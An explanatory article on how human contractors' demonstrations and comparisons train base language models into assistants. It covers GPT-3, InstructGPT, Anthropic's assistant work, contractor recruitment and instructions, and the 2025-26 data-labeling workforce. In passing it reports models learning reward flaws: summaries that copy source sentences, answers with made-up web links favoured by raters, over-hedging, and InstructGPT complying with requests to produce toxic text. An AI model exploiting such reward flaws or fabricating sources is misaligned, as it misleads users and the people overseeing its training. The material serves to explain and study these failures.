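# How human feedback from contractors trains language models to answer any prompt

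## What a model trained only on web text does with a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The second, post-training, covers all later training that shapes how the model responds. Much of the material for post-training has come from contractors, whom developers pay (usually through an outside firm or platform) to write, compare or check the model's answers. Researchers also call them labelers, annotators, raters or crowdworkers.

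A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer requests.

### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining the network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Multiplying the one-step probabilities gives a probability for a text of any length:

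$$p(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} p(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a possible continuation, the probability of $y$ given $x$ is $p(y \mid x) = p(xy)/p(x)$. This is roughly the share of texts opening with $x$ that continue with $y$. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The formula doesn't measure whether $y$ is useful to the person who typed $x$. If a sentence on the web is mostly followed by something other than an answer, a well-trained base model will mostly continue it the same way.

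The standard example is GPT-3, which the company OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). It has 175 billion parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. A filtered crawl of the web from 2016 to 2019 supplied 60% of the training mix, a second web collection supplied 22%, and books and Wikipedia made up the rest.

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had post-trained with contractors' help. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compares the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT responded with a sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them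 back for everyone to see.

GPT-3's output is quite good as a continuation. On a web page, a sentence like that one standing alone probably belongs to a list of exercises or essay topics, where the next line is another item in the same style. This is a guess about the training pages, but other outputs fit it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, includes two examples. GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When asked what a certain list in a short program was for, it continued with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam paper, without giving an answer.

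Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate their point, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time. Mixed results are to be expected, because an answer and more exam text are both likely continuations of the prompt. The complaint against the base model is therefore that it is unreliable. Fortune (2022) also hedged, writing that GPT-3 "might well" respond to the moon-landing prompt with similar phrases. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the general reason in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task" that a user wants done.

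### Prompting with examples

A base model often already has the knowledge an answer needs, so researchers first tried to get the answer by writing prompts that made it the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three cases, and the examples are part of the text it continues.

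One of their tests, LAMBADA, shows how examples in the prompt help. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but a base model has no cue that the passage should end after one word, so it also assigns probability to other valid continuations. Putting fill-in-the-blank sentences in the prompt, each followed by a single word, makes a one-word ending the obvious continuation. The other three tests below ask factual questions without giving the model any documents to consult. The figures are GPT-3's accuracy in per cent, as Brown and colleagues measured it.

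| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt nearly triples the score on WebQuestions without any new training. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the examples made up for this. The score on LAMBADA dips with a single example, and they guess that the model needs several to recognise the pattern.

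*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) offers a theory of why a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Documents tend to stay on one theme, so a model that predicts them well must infer from the opening what sort of document it is. A run of examples is then strong evidence about the "concept" they share. Small experiments on synthetic text reproduced the effect, along with some quirks known from large models. Results depended on the order of the examples, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving several. The evidence for models of GPT-3's size is more indirect.

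This left much of the work to the user. Someone who wanted the moon landing explained would have had to write two or three questions with child-level answers, then add their own question and leave the answer blank. Ouyang and colleagues list schematic examples of what people sent to GPT-3, and many of them set up a short scene. In one, a parent says their second grader asked what a passage means. After the passage, the parent says they rephrased it "in plain terms that a second grader could understand", and the prompt ends in a colon, so the most likely continuation is the explanation.

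A general-purpose preamble could spare users some of this. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. The winning preamble improved GPT-3's outputs, though contractors still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time, down from 85% without it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. With this prompt, large models kept their other abilities, while small ones typically got worse at their tasks. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations contained a refusal.

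Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model may only be able to imitate some blend of its training text. For example, it may write like an assistant who can book flights, even though it can't book them.

### Base models since GPT-3

GPT-3 is a cleaner example of a base model than most of its successors because its training text dates from before chat assistants were in wide use. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively clean base model because newer ones such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the outputs of other language models.

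Some of the mixing is deliberate. Many developers now insert a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, and its data often includes instructions with answers, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). Developers have a motive to include them because they can raise benchmark scores. In an experiment in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), two copies of one model finished pretraining on the same natural text, but one also received 7% instruction data. That copy scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is enough to reorder public leaderboards. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns the pretraining documents themselves into instructions with answers, about three pairs per document. The larger of its two datasets has about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3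 was trained on.

These models still need post-training. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that instruction-tuned versions of Lucie-7B, a multilingual model, were released partly because a base model has not learned "basic skills like answering questions", which makes it hard to judge by talking to it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompts contained the special markers that chat software puts around each turn. But a 2026 base model might well answer the moon-landing prompt outright, and "raw web text" describes its training much less accurately than it described GPT-3's.

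In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford avoid the problem by training a base model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. To turn it into a conversation partner, they needed instruction data from the same period. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, notes that they took instruction-response pairs from reference works of the time.

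### What an arbitrary prompt can ask for

An assistant for the public has to handle prompts that nobody prepared a preamble for. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent to early InstructGPT models asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which suit automatic scoring. Most of the rest have no answer key, so somebody has to judge whether the output is any good.

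In the larger of the two sets of prompts that contractors annotated for training, about 26% of the prompts contained explicit constraints, such as a maximum length, and about 8% were ambiguous. One illustrative prompt reads, in full, "start with where". Even after post-training, InstructGPT performed worse when a prompt combined several constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

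Prompts with false premises are harder, because the model shouldn't simply go along with them. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with a mock dialogue in which the awakened mind tastes of smelly feet. InstructGPT took the question seriously and attributed several theories to unnamed experts, then conceded that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises.

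Askell and colleagues say that a good assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless in such cases, and much of the field has since adopted these three words. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks a follow-up question when it lacks a necessary detail, and redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about its own abilities, with the right degree of confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. Askell and colleagues admit that the criteria are partly subjective and that they conflict, most plainly when a user wants help harming someone else, so whoever deploys the assistant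 has to decide how to balance them.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement learning

The usual way to train a base model towards this behaviour has three steps, each of which has a section of its own below.

Contractors first write demonstrations, which are examples of the answers the model should give, such as a few sentences explaining the moon landing to a small child. The developer then trains the base model further on prompts paired with these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text.

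Next, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt, and contractors judge which are better. The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these judgements. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score that predicts which answers people will prefer.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, subtracted from the score, keeps the policy close to the model it started from. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have since used AI models and automatic checks for some of the judging.

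### Where the method came from

Learning from human comparisons entered modern deep learning through work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A network trained to predict their choices supplied the reward for everything else the system did, so people had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. Training a new behaviour took about an hour of human time.

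*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a pretrained language model and GPT-3's predecessor, using the KL penalty to keep its text coherent. Training on 5,000 comparisons changed the style in which the model continued a story, and people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. The contractors' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some contractors apparently used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

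*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summaries of Reddit posts with larger models, supervised training before reinforcement learning, and much closer supervision of the contractors. People preferred the summaries from the smaller model trained on feedback 61% of the time when comparing them with summaries written by Reddit users. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written references, without any training on news, but summarising was still the only task they were trained to do.

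Askell and colleagues widened the aim to a general assistant. They built a chat interface where a person could bring any text-based task, see two answers and choose one, so that ordinary use produced comparisons. They also found that learning from preferences had a clear advantage over imitation on tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees, but little advantage where answers either pass or fail. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the full sequence to prompts from OpenAI's customers, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking the answers.

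## The contractors and the instructions they follow

Human feedback records the choices that particular people made under particular instructions. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on an assistant trained with human feedback. The two companies used similar training methods but chose and instructed their contractors quite differently.

### Two ways of choosing people

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Some of the prompts from OpenAI's customers dealt with controversial or distressing subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice such material and respond to it well. They gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

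- Candidates marked which prompts and answers were "sensitive", meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, whether sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had marked the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
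- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI asked the last question because it wanted a team whose members could between them recognise offensive content about many different groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic criteria. The soft cutoffs were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing grade of 6. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymised results.

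Two of the test's four parts scored candidates on how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. Someone with good but unusual judgement would have scored badly, so the test must have skewed the team towards people who already thought like the researchers.

After hiring the contractors, the researchers trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make communication easier. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, the 19 contractors who replied mostly said they enjoyed the tasks and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive.

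Anthropic took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. One reason was that they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, and long written definitions would partly undermine that use.

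The researchers began with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and invited US-based workers who held the site's "master" qualification. They also tried the general and international pool, where spot checks suggested much lower quality, but they did not study this systematically. Rather than test everyone, they read the conversations that the most prolific workers had with the model. These were roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers put those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied on a list of "select" workers, and kept in touch with them by Slack and email for the rest of the project. They banned a small number of people for very poor work.

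Bai and colleagues never filtered people by the quality of their labels, meaning which answers they chose. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also tend to be good judges of answers, and writing is much easier to check. They later hired through Upwork too, with similarly light vetting. Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful work, while Mechanical Turk's workers, who are paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied most of it.

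The drawback of this approach is unreliable labels. When Bai and colleagues checked afterwards, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor. Individual noise can average out over many thousands of choices, and it may have done so here, since the largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But the comparison rests on about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were not a good sample.

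Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most people make. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing made-up web addresses, though clicking on one would have shown that it didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices will presumably learn to score answers with links higher, even if the links don't work.

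Nobody tried both recruitment methods on the same model, so it's hard to say which was better. One result from OpenAI suggests that screening mattered less than one might think. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test and used none of their work for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened contractors. But InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that almost anyone could probably see it. Careful selection should matter more for close comparisons and for sensitive prompts, which made up about 7% of the training set for comparisons.

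### What the instructions decide

OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations, about a page long, explain helpful, truthful and harmless in terms a contractor can check. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than call the matter "not totally clear". A harmless answer avoids abusive language and bad real-world advice, among other things.

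Early in the project, contractors had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it was too vague and required too much speculation about how someone would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained sexual content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

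The instructions matter most when the aims conflict. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote.

The researchers did not use the second order throughout because putting harmlessness first in training means teaching the model to refuse some requests, and how much it should refuse depends on the product. The model might also have generalised too far and refused innocent requests. They left these problems for later work.

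Contractors were normally to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They were to make an exception if the other answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. For example, a full explanation of how to repot a plant that gets a minor detail wrong would rank above an accurate but nearly empty answer. If the question were about the dose of a drug, the accurate answer would rank higher, even if the gap in helpfulness and the size of the error were the same. For borderline cases, contractors were to imagine needing help with the task themselves and ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

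InstructGPT was trained on data that put the user first, and it behaves about as one would expect. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation is perhaps that it mostly does what the user asks, even where this could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, partly because GPT-3 is worse at following any instruction, including a bad one.

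Smaller details in the instructions may also affect the model's behavior. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty appropriately, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and only at the end said that the pumpkin might be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors rated hedged answers higher and that the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this by changing the instruction and training again, and they say that the effect of different instructions on data and models needs more study.

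These instructions were internal documents that changed during the project, but Ouyang and colleagues printed long excerpts in an appendix. OpenAI later published some of its rules itself. In February 2023 it released the part of its guidelines for ChatGPT's human reviewers that dealt with political and controversial topics. In May 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave. OpenAI said the document drew partly on guidance it had already used for RLHF, and that it intended researchers and AI trainers to use it as guidelines.

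The Model Spec, which OpenAI has revised several times, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules override the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions override those of users. Other behaviours are defaults, which developers or users can change. This partly solves the problem that made Ouyang and colleagues postpone refusals, because a developer can adjust a default to suit the product. Contractors must still make many judgements that no general document can settle, such as which of two explanations of a tax rule is clearer. Individual projects also have their own instructions, which are usually confidential.

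### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of one set of contractors, who did paid work under instructions from OpenAI. This is a more modest claim than training a model on "human preferences" or "human values", which is how alignment researchers often describe such work. Ouyang and colleagues also identify four groups whose wishes ended up in the data.

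The contractors who wrote and ranked the answers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi (about four people each), 17% were American, and three quarters were under 35.

OpenAI's researchers had at least as much influence as the contractors, because they wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases in the chat room. They had also picked contractors who agreed with them.

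Customers also shaped the data by sending the prompts. A model is trained on what its customers ask for, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The contractors could not correct for this because they saw only the prompt, not who had sent it or why.

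For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people in the company's networks.

Disagreement within a group is harder to see. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, although any two contractors disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. If seven in ten contractors prefer a blunt answer to some kind of question and three in ten prefer a gentle one, no one can tell from a single label per comparison whether the contractors differ in taste or were careless. The reward model will tend to score blunt answers higher, and reinforcement learning will then make the language model blunt with everybody. Ouyang and colleagues accept that following the average may be wrong in such cases and suggest, for instance, giving more weight to contractors from a minority group when a text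 mainly affects that group.

The researchers set out to show that the technique can align a model with a specific group for a specific purpose. They say that neither they, the contractors nor the customers are necessarily the right source of preferences. They also think it is impossible to train one system that suits everyone. Different groups might have models tuned to their own values, but someone would still have to decide which groups to represent, and such models could affect people outside those groups.

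Anthropic's hands-off instructions gave crowdworkers more influence, but most of it went to the 20 or so who wrote most of the data. These workers stayed on because researchers liked their conversations. Bai and colleagues similarly say that their reward model's scores predict how often users will prefer one model to another, provided that the crowdworkers are representative of those users.

### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

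OpenAI's 40 contractors were few enough to share one chat room. By September 2026, the company's projects could involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

Specialist firms recruit most of these people. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which pitch themselves as an Uber for people who can train AI and sign up bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Recruitment has moved towards professionals because models can now produce work that takes expertise to judge. Any adult can tell whether an account of the moon landing would make sense to a small child, but it takes a lawyer to see that a well-written contract clause wouldn't hold up. In 2022, OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip evaluations that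 needed expertise they lacked, but a developer that wants its model to do professional work can't leave those prompts out.

Demand for contractors now extends to almost every occupation. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, mentions Mercor advertisements for medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives. Journalists are also in demand, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work of training models as essentially editorial because it involves judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well organised. Much of the newer work also involves writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers.

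Estimates of the workforce's size come mainly from the firms, which benefit from looking large. Scale AI has claimed more than 700,000 graduates, but has not made clear how many are working at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day in August 2026. Slashdot's summary had put the daily payout at over $1.5 million. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) that he plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people, so he is probably expressing enthusiasm rather than a literal target.

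Pay varies widely. Slashdot gives advertised rates of $20 to $185 an hour for contract work at Mercor, and up to $1,000 an hour at Surge AI for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. Contractors on a Mercor project for Meta say they got $21 an hour for tagging what appeared in Instagram videos, and later $16 for the same work.

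The high rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. If Mercor's two figures are right, the average contractor makes about $130 a day, which is about an hour and twenty minutes of work at $100 an hour. Either most contractors earn far less than $100 an hour or they don't get many hours, and their own accounts suggest both.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who takes this work: professionals who have lost or may lose their jobs, writers without enough work, employees looking for a second income, and new graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market. Many know they may be helping to automate their own occupation. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was "training AI to take my job someday".

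Recruitment has also changed. Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants by video, and contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives. Contractors have also described background checks and software that monitors their computers. Managers commonly refer to the developer only as "the client", so many contractors do not know whose model they are training or what the data is for, whereas OpenAI's contractors in 2022 knew who their questions were going to.

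### How working conditions can affect the data

A model can pick up contractors' shortcuts, as the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries showed. The reports from 2025 and 2026 describe conditions that could encourage such shortcuts. They're mostly accounts by individual contractors, often anonymous because of the confidentiality agreements, and they describe the work rather than the models.

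Contractors often mention time limits. A retail specialist on one Mercor project had to invent requests for data dashboards that a model would fail at, which is slow work because models fail in unexpected places. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two commercial chatbots how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Other contractors have said that they read the instructions off the clock or finished tasks unpaid because they were afraid of losing their place on a project. The recorded times leave out this work, so the limits look achievable and the firms have no reason to relax them.

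Contractors also complain of unclear grading standards and describe inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions. One contractor, a television producer, said that people who might dismiss him for judging wrongly sometimes answered detailed questions in Slack with a picture of a corgi and the words "Use your judgment". On the Instagram project, thousands of contractors moved to a new Slack workspace at the lower rate and found no support channels or team leaders. Bai and colleagues also told people to use their judgement, but didn't penalise them for choices the researchers disagreed with. Contractors who have to guess at a hidden standard will probably choose cautiously, so the data will record their guesses about the standard instead of their own preferences.

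Projects can also stop suddenly. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, counted seven projects on four platforms that hired and then fired her between February and April 2026, Longreads reports. People in the industry attribute these stops to how laboratories buy data. A laboratory might find that its model is weak at chemistry and order data from chemists. It trains on the first batch and pauses the project while it looks at the results. It may then want a slightly different kind of data, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task longer, the supplier's original price no longer covers the work, so the supplier cuts the pay or the time allowed.

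This is a sensible way for the laboratory to buy data, but the team constantly changes. Bai and colleagues kept the same select workers throughout their research and thought the quality of their work probably improved over the project. A firm that replaces people every few weeks loses some of that improvement.

Mercor told Longreads that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies gave similar replies. Separately, Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Workers have sued Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, arguing that firms with so much control over the work should treat them as employees.

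Using AI is the offence most likely to end a contract. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that firms had dismissed people for it. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using it after needing "a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work.

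Developers pay for human answers and judgements to correct their models' faults, so they object when contractors paste in answers from a chatbot, which may contain the same faults. Repeated training on generated text can also make models steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse. Developers do use AI-written data and AI judges on purpose, but then they know which model produced what and can check it, which they can't do when a contractor hides the source.

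Contractors who use AI are difficult to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI-detection tools, which it calls unreliable, or to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and automatic translation. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work that arrives suspiciously fast. They're supposed to judge the overall pattern. They're also not supposed to tell contractors what gave them away, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy presumably also makes it hard for honest contractors with a formulaic style to defend themselves. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

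Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies and claimed to sabotage them by choosing between answers at random or picking the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

Rough arithmetic supports the doubt. Suppose that contractors pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, and that one of them starts picking the worse answer 75% of the time. If 500 people share the work equally, the proportion of correct choices falls from 75% to 74.9%. Anthropic's 20 most prolific crowdworkers each supplied about 4% of the data on average, so if one of them had done the same, the proportion would have fallen to 73%. Even that drop is small compared with the ordinary disagreement between honest contractors. The danger is greater when few people cover a subject. If three tax lawyers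 share a project and each comparison gets only one judgement, one careless or hostile lawyer spoils a third of the data, and nobody else's vote corrects it.

Hurried or AI-assisted work may do more harm than sabotage, because many people under the same pressure will take the same shortcuts, and those errors don't cancel out. Measuring the harm would take a controlled experiment. A developer could have two groups of contractors do the same tasks, one with generous time limits and one with tight ones, train a copy of the same model on each group's data, and compare the results.

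## Supervised fine-tuning on answers people wrote

Supervised fine-tuning changes only the text that the base model learns to predict, so any change in the model's behaviour has to come from the contractors' demonstrations.

### How one answer changes the model

Suppose a contractor receives the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" and writes "People flew to the moon." This answer and the probabilities below are made up, and a real answer would be longer.

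Software first wraps both texts in a chat format. It puts one marker before the user's turn, another where the assistant's turn begins and a third where the answer ends. These markers are special tokens that don't appear in ordinary text, so the model has to learn what they mean during fine-tuning. When someone uses the finished assistant, the chat application adds the same markers around their message. The model then always starts writing right after the marker that came before each answer in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 had no such cue, so it could continue the moon-landing prompt as if it were one item in a list of exercises.

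The training program then computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the contractor's answer. If $x$ is the prompt with its markers and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is small when the model gave the contractor's next token a high probability and large when it gave a low one. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum smaller. The prompt's tokens add nothing to the sum, because the model is supposed to answer prompts rather than write them. Meta's researchers trained their Llama 2-Chat models this way, setting the loss on prompt tokens to zero (*Llama 2*, 2023). They joined all their prompts and answers end to end to fill sequences of 4,096 tokens.

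The table shows the worked example, with the end marker as the last token of the answer. "Before" is the base model, and "after" is the same model after training on many demonstrations.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| flew | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| to | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
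| moon | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| end marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Whole answer | 0.0000013 | 13.56 | 0.012 | 4.40 |

Nearly two thirds of the initial loss comes from "People" and the end marker. The base model assigns most of the probability to another exercise at the point where the answer should start, and it assigns little to the text ending after one sentence. "The moon" adds little to the loss even before fine-tuning, because the model already learned to predict such sentences during pretraining.

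The loss depends on the contractor's exact words. If the model had given "Astronauts" a higher probability than the contractor's first word, the loss would penalize it, even though an answer starting with "Astronauts" might be just as good. A harmless synonym and a factual error raise the loss equally if they take the same amount of probability away from the contractor's word.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations

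OpenAI needed prompts before it could collect answers. Its customers were sending GPT-3 text to continue and seldom wrote plain instructions, since GPT-3 handled those badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had contractors write the first prompts as well as the answers. They asked for three kinds:

- For plain prompts, contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied.
- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several questions with answers to go with it. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, followed by tweets labelled "Positive" or "Negative".
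- For user-based prompts, they wrote requests that matched the uses people had described when applying to join OpenAI's waitlist. To protect the applicants, a separate contractor first turned the applications into vague, general tasks.

OpenAI used this data to train the first InstructGPT model, which it released to customers as a beta in early 2021. Customers could now send instructions and get answers, so the researchers started collecting customers' prompts from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI notified customers there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, and kept prompts containing personal information out of the training set. The contractors who answered the prompts had to work out what the customer wanted, and could skip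 a prompt if the task was very unclear.

The final training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by contractors and 1,430 by customers. Contractors wrote less than these numbers suggest, because the researchers made several training examples from each few-shot prompt. They could turn an instruction with five question-answer pairs into five examples, each with a different question for the model to answer and the other four pairs in the prompt. This probably explains why contractors' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens and the answers only 18. The medians for customers' prompts and their answers were 67 and 39 tokens.

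Based on their average lengths, the answers in the training set total roughly 550,000 tokens. GPT-3's pretraining used more than 500,000 times as many.

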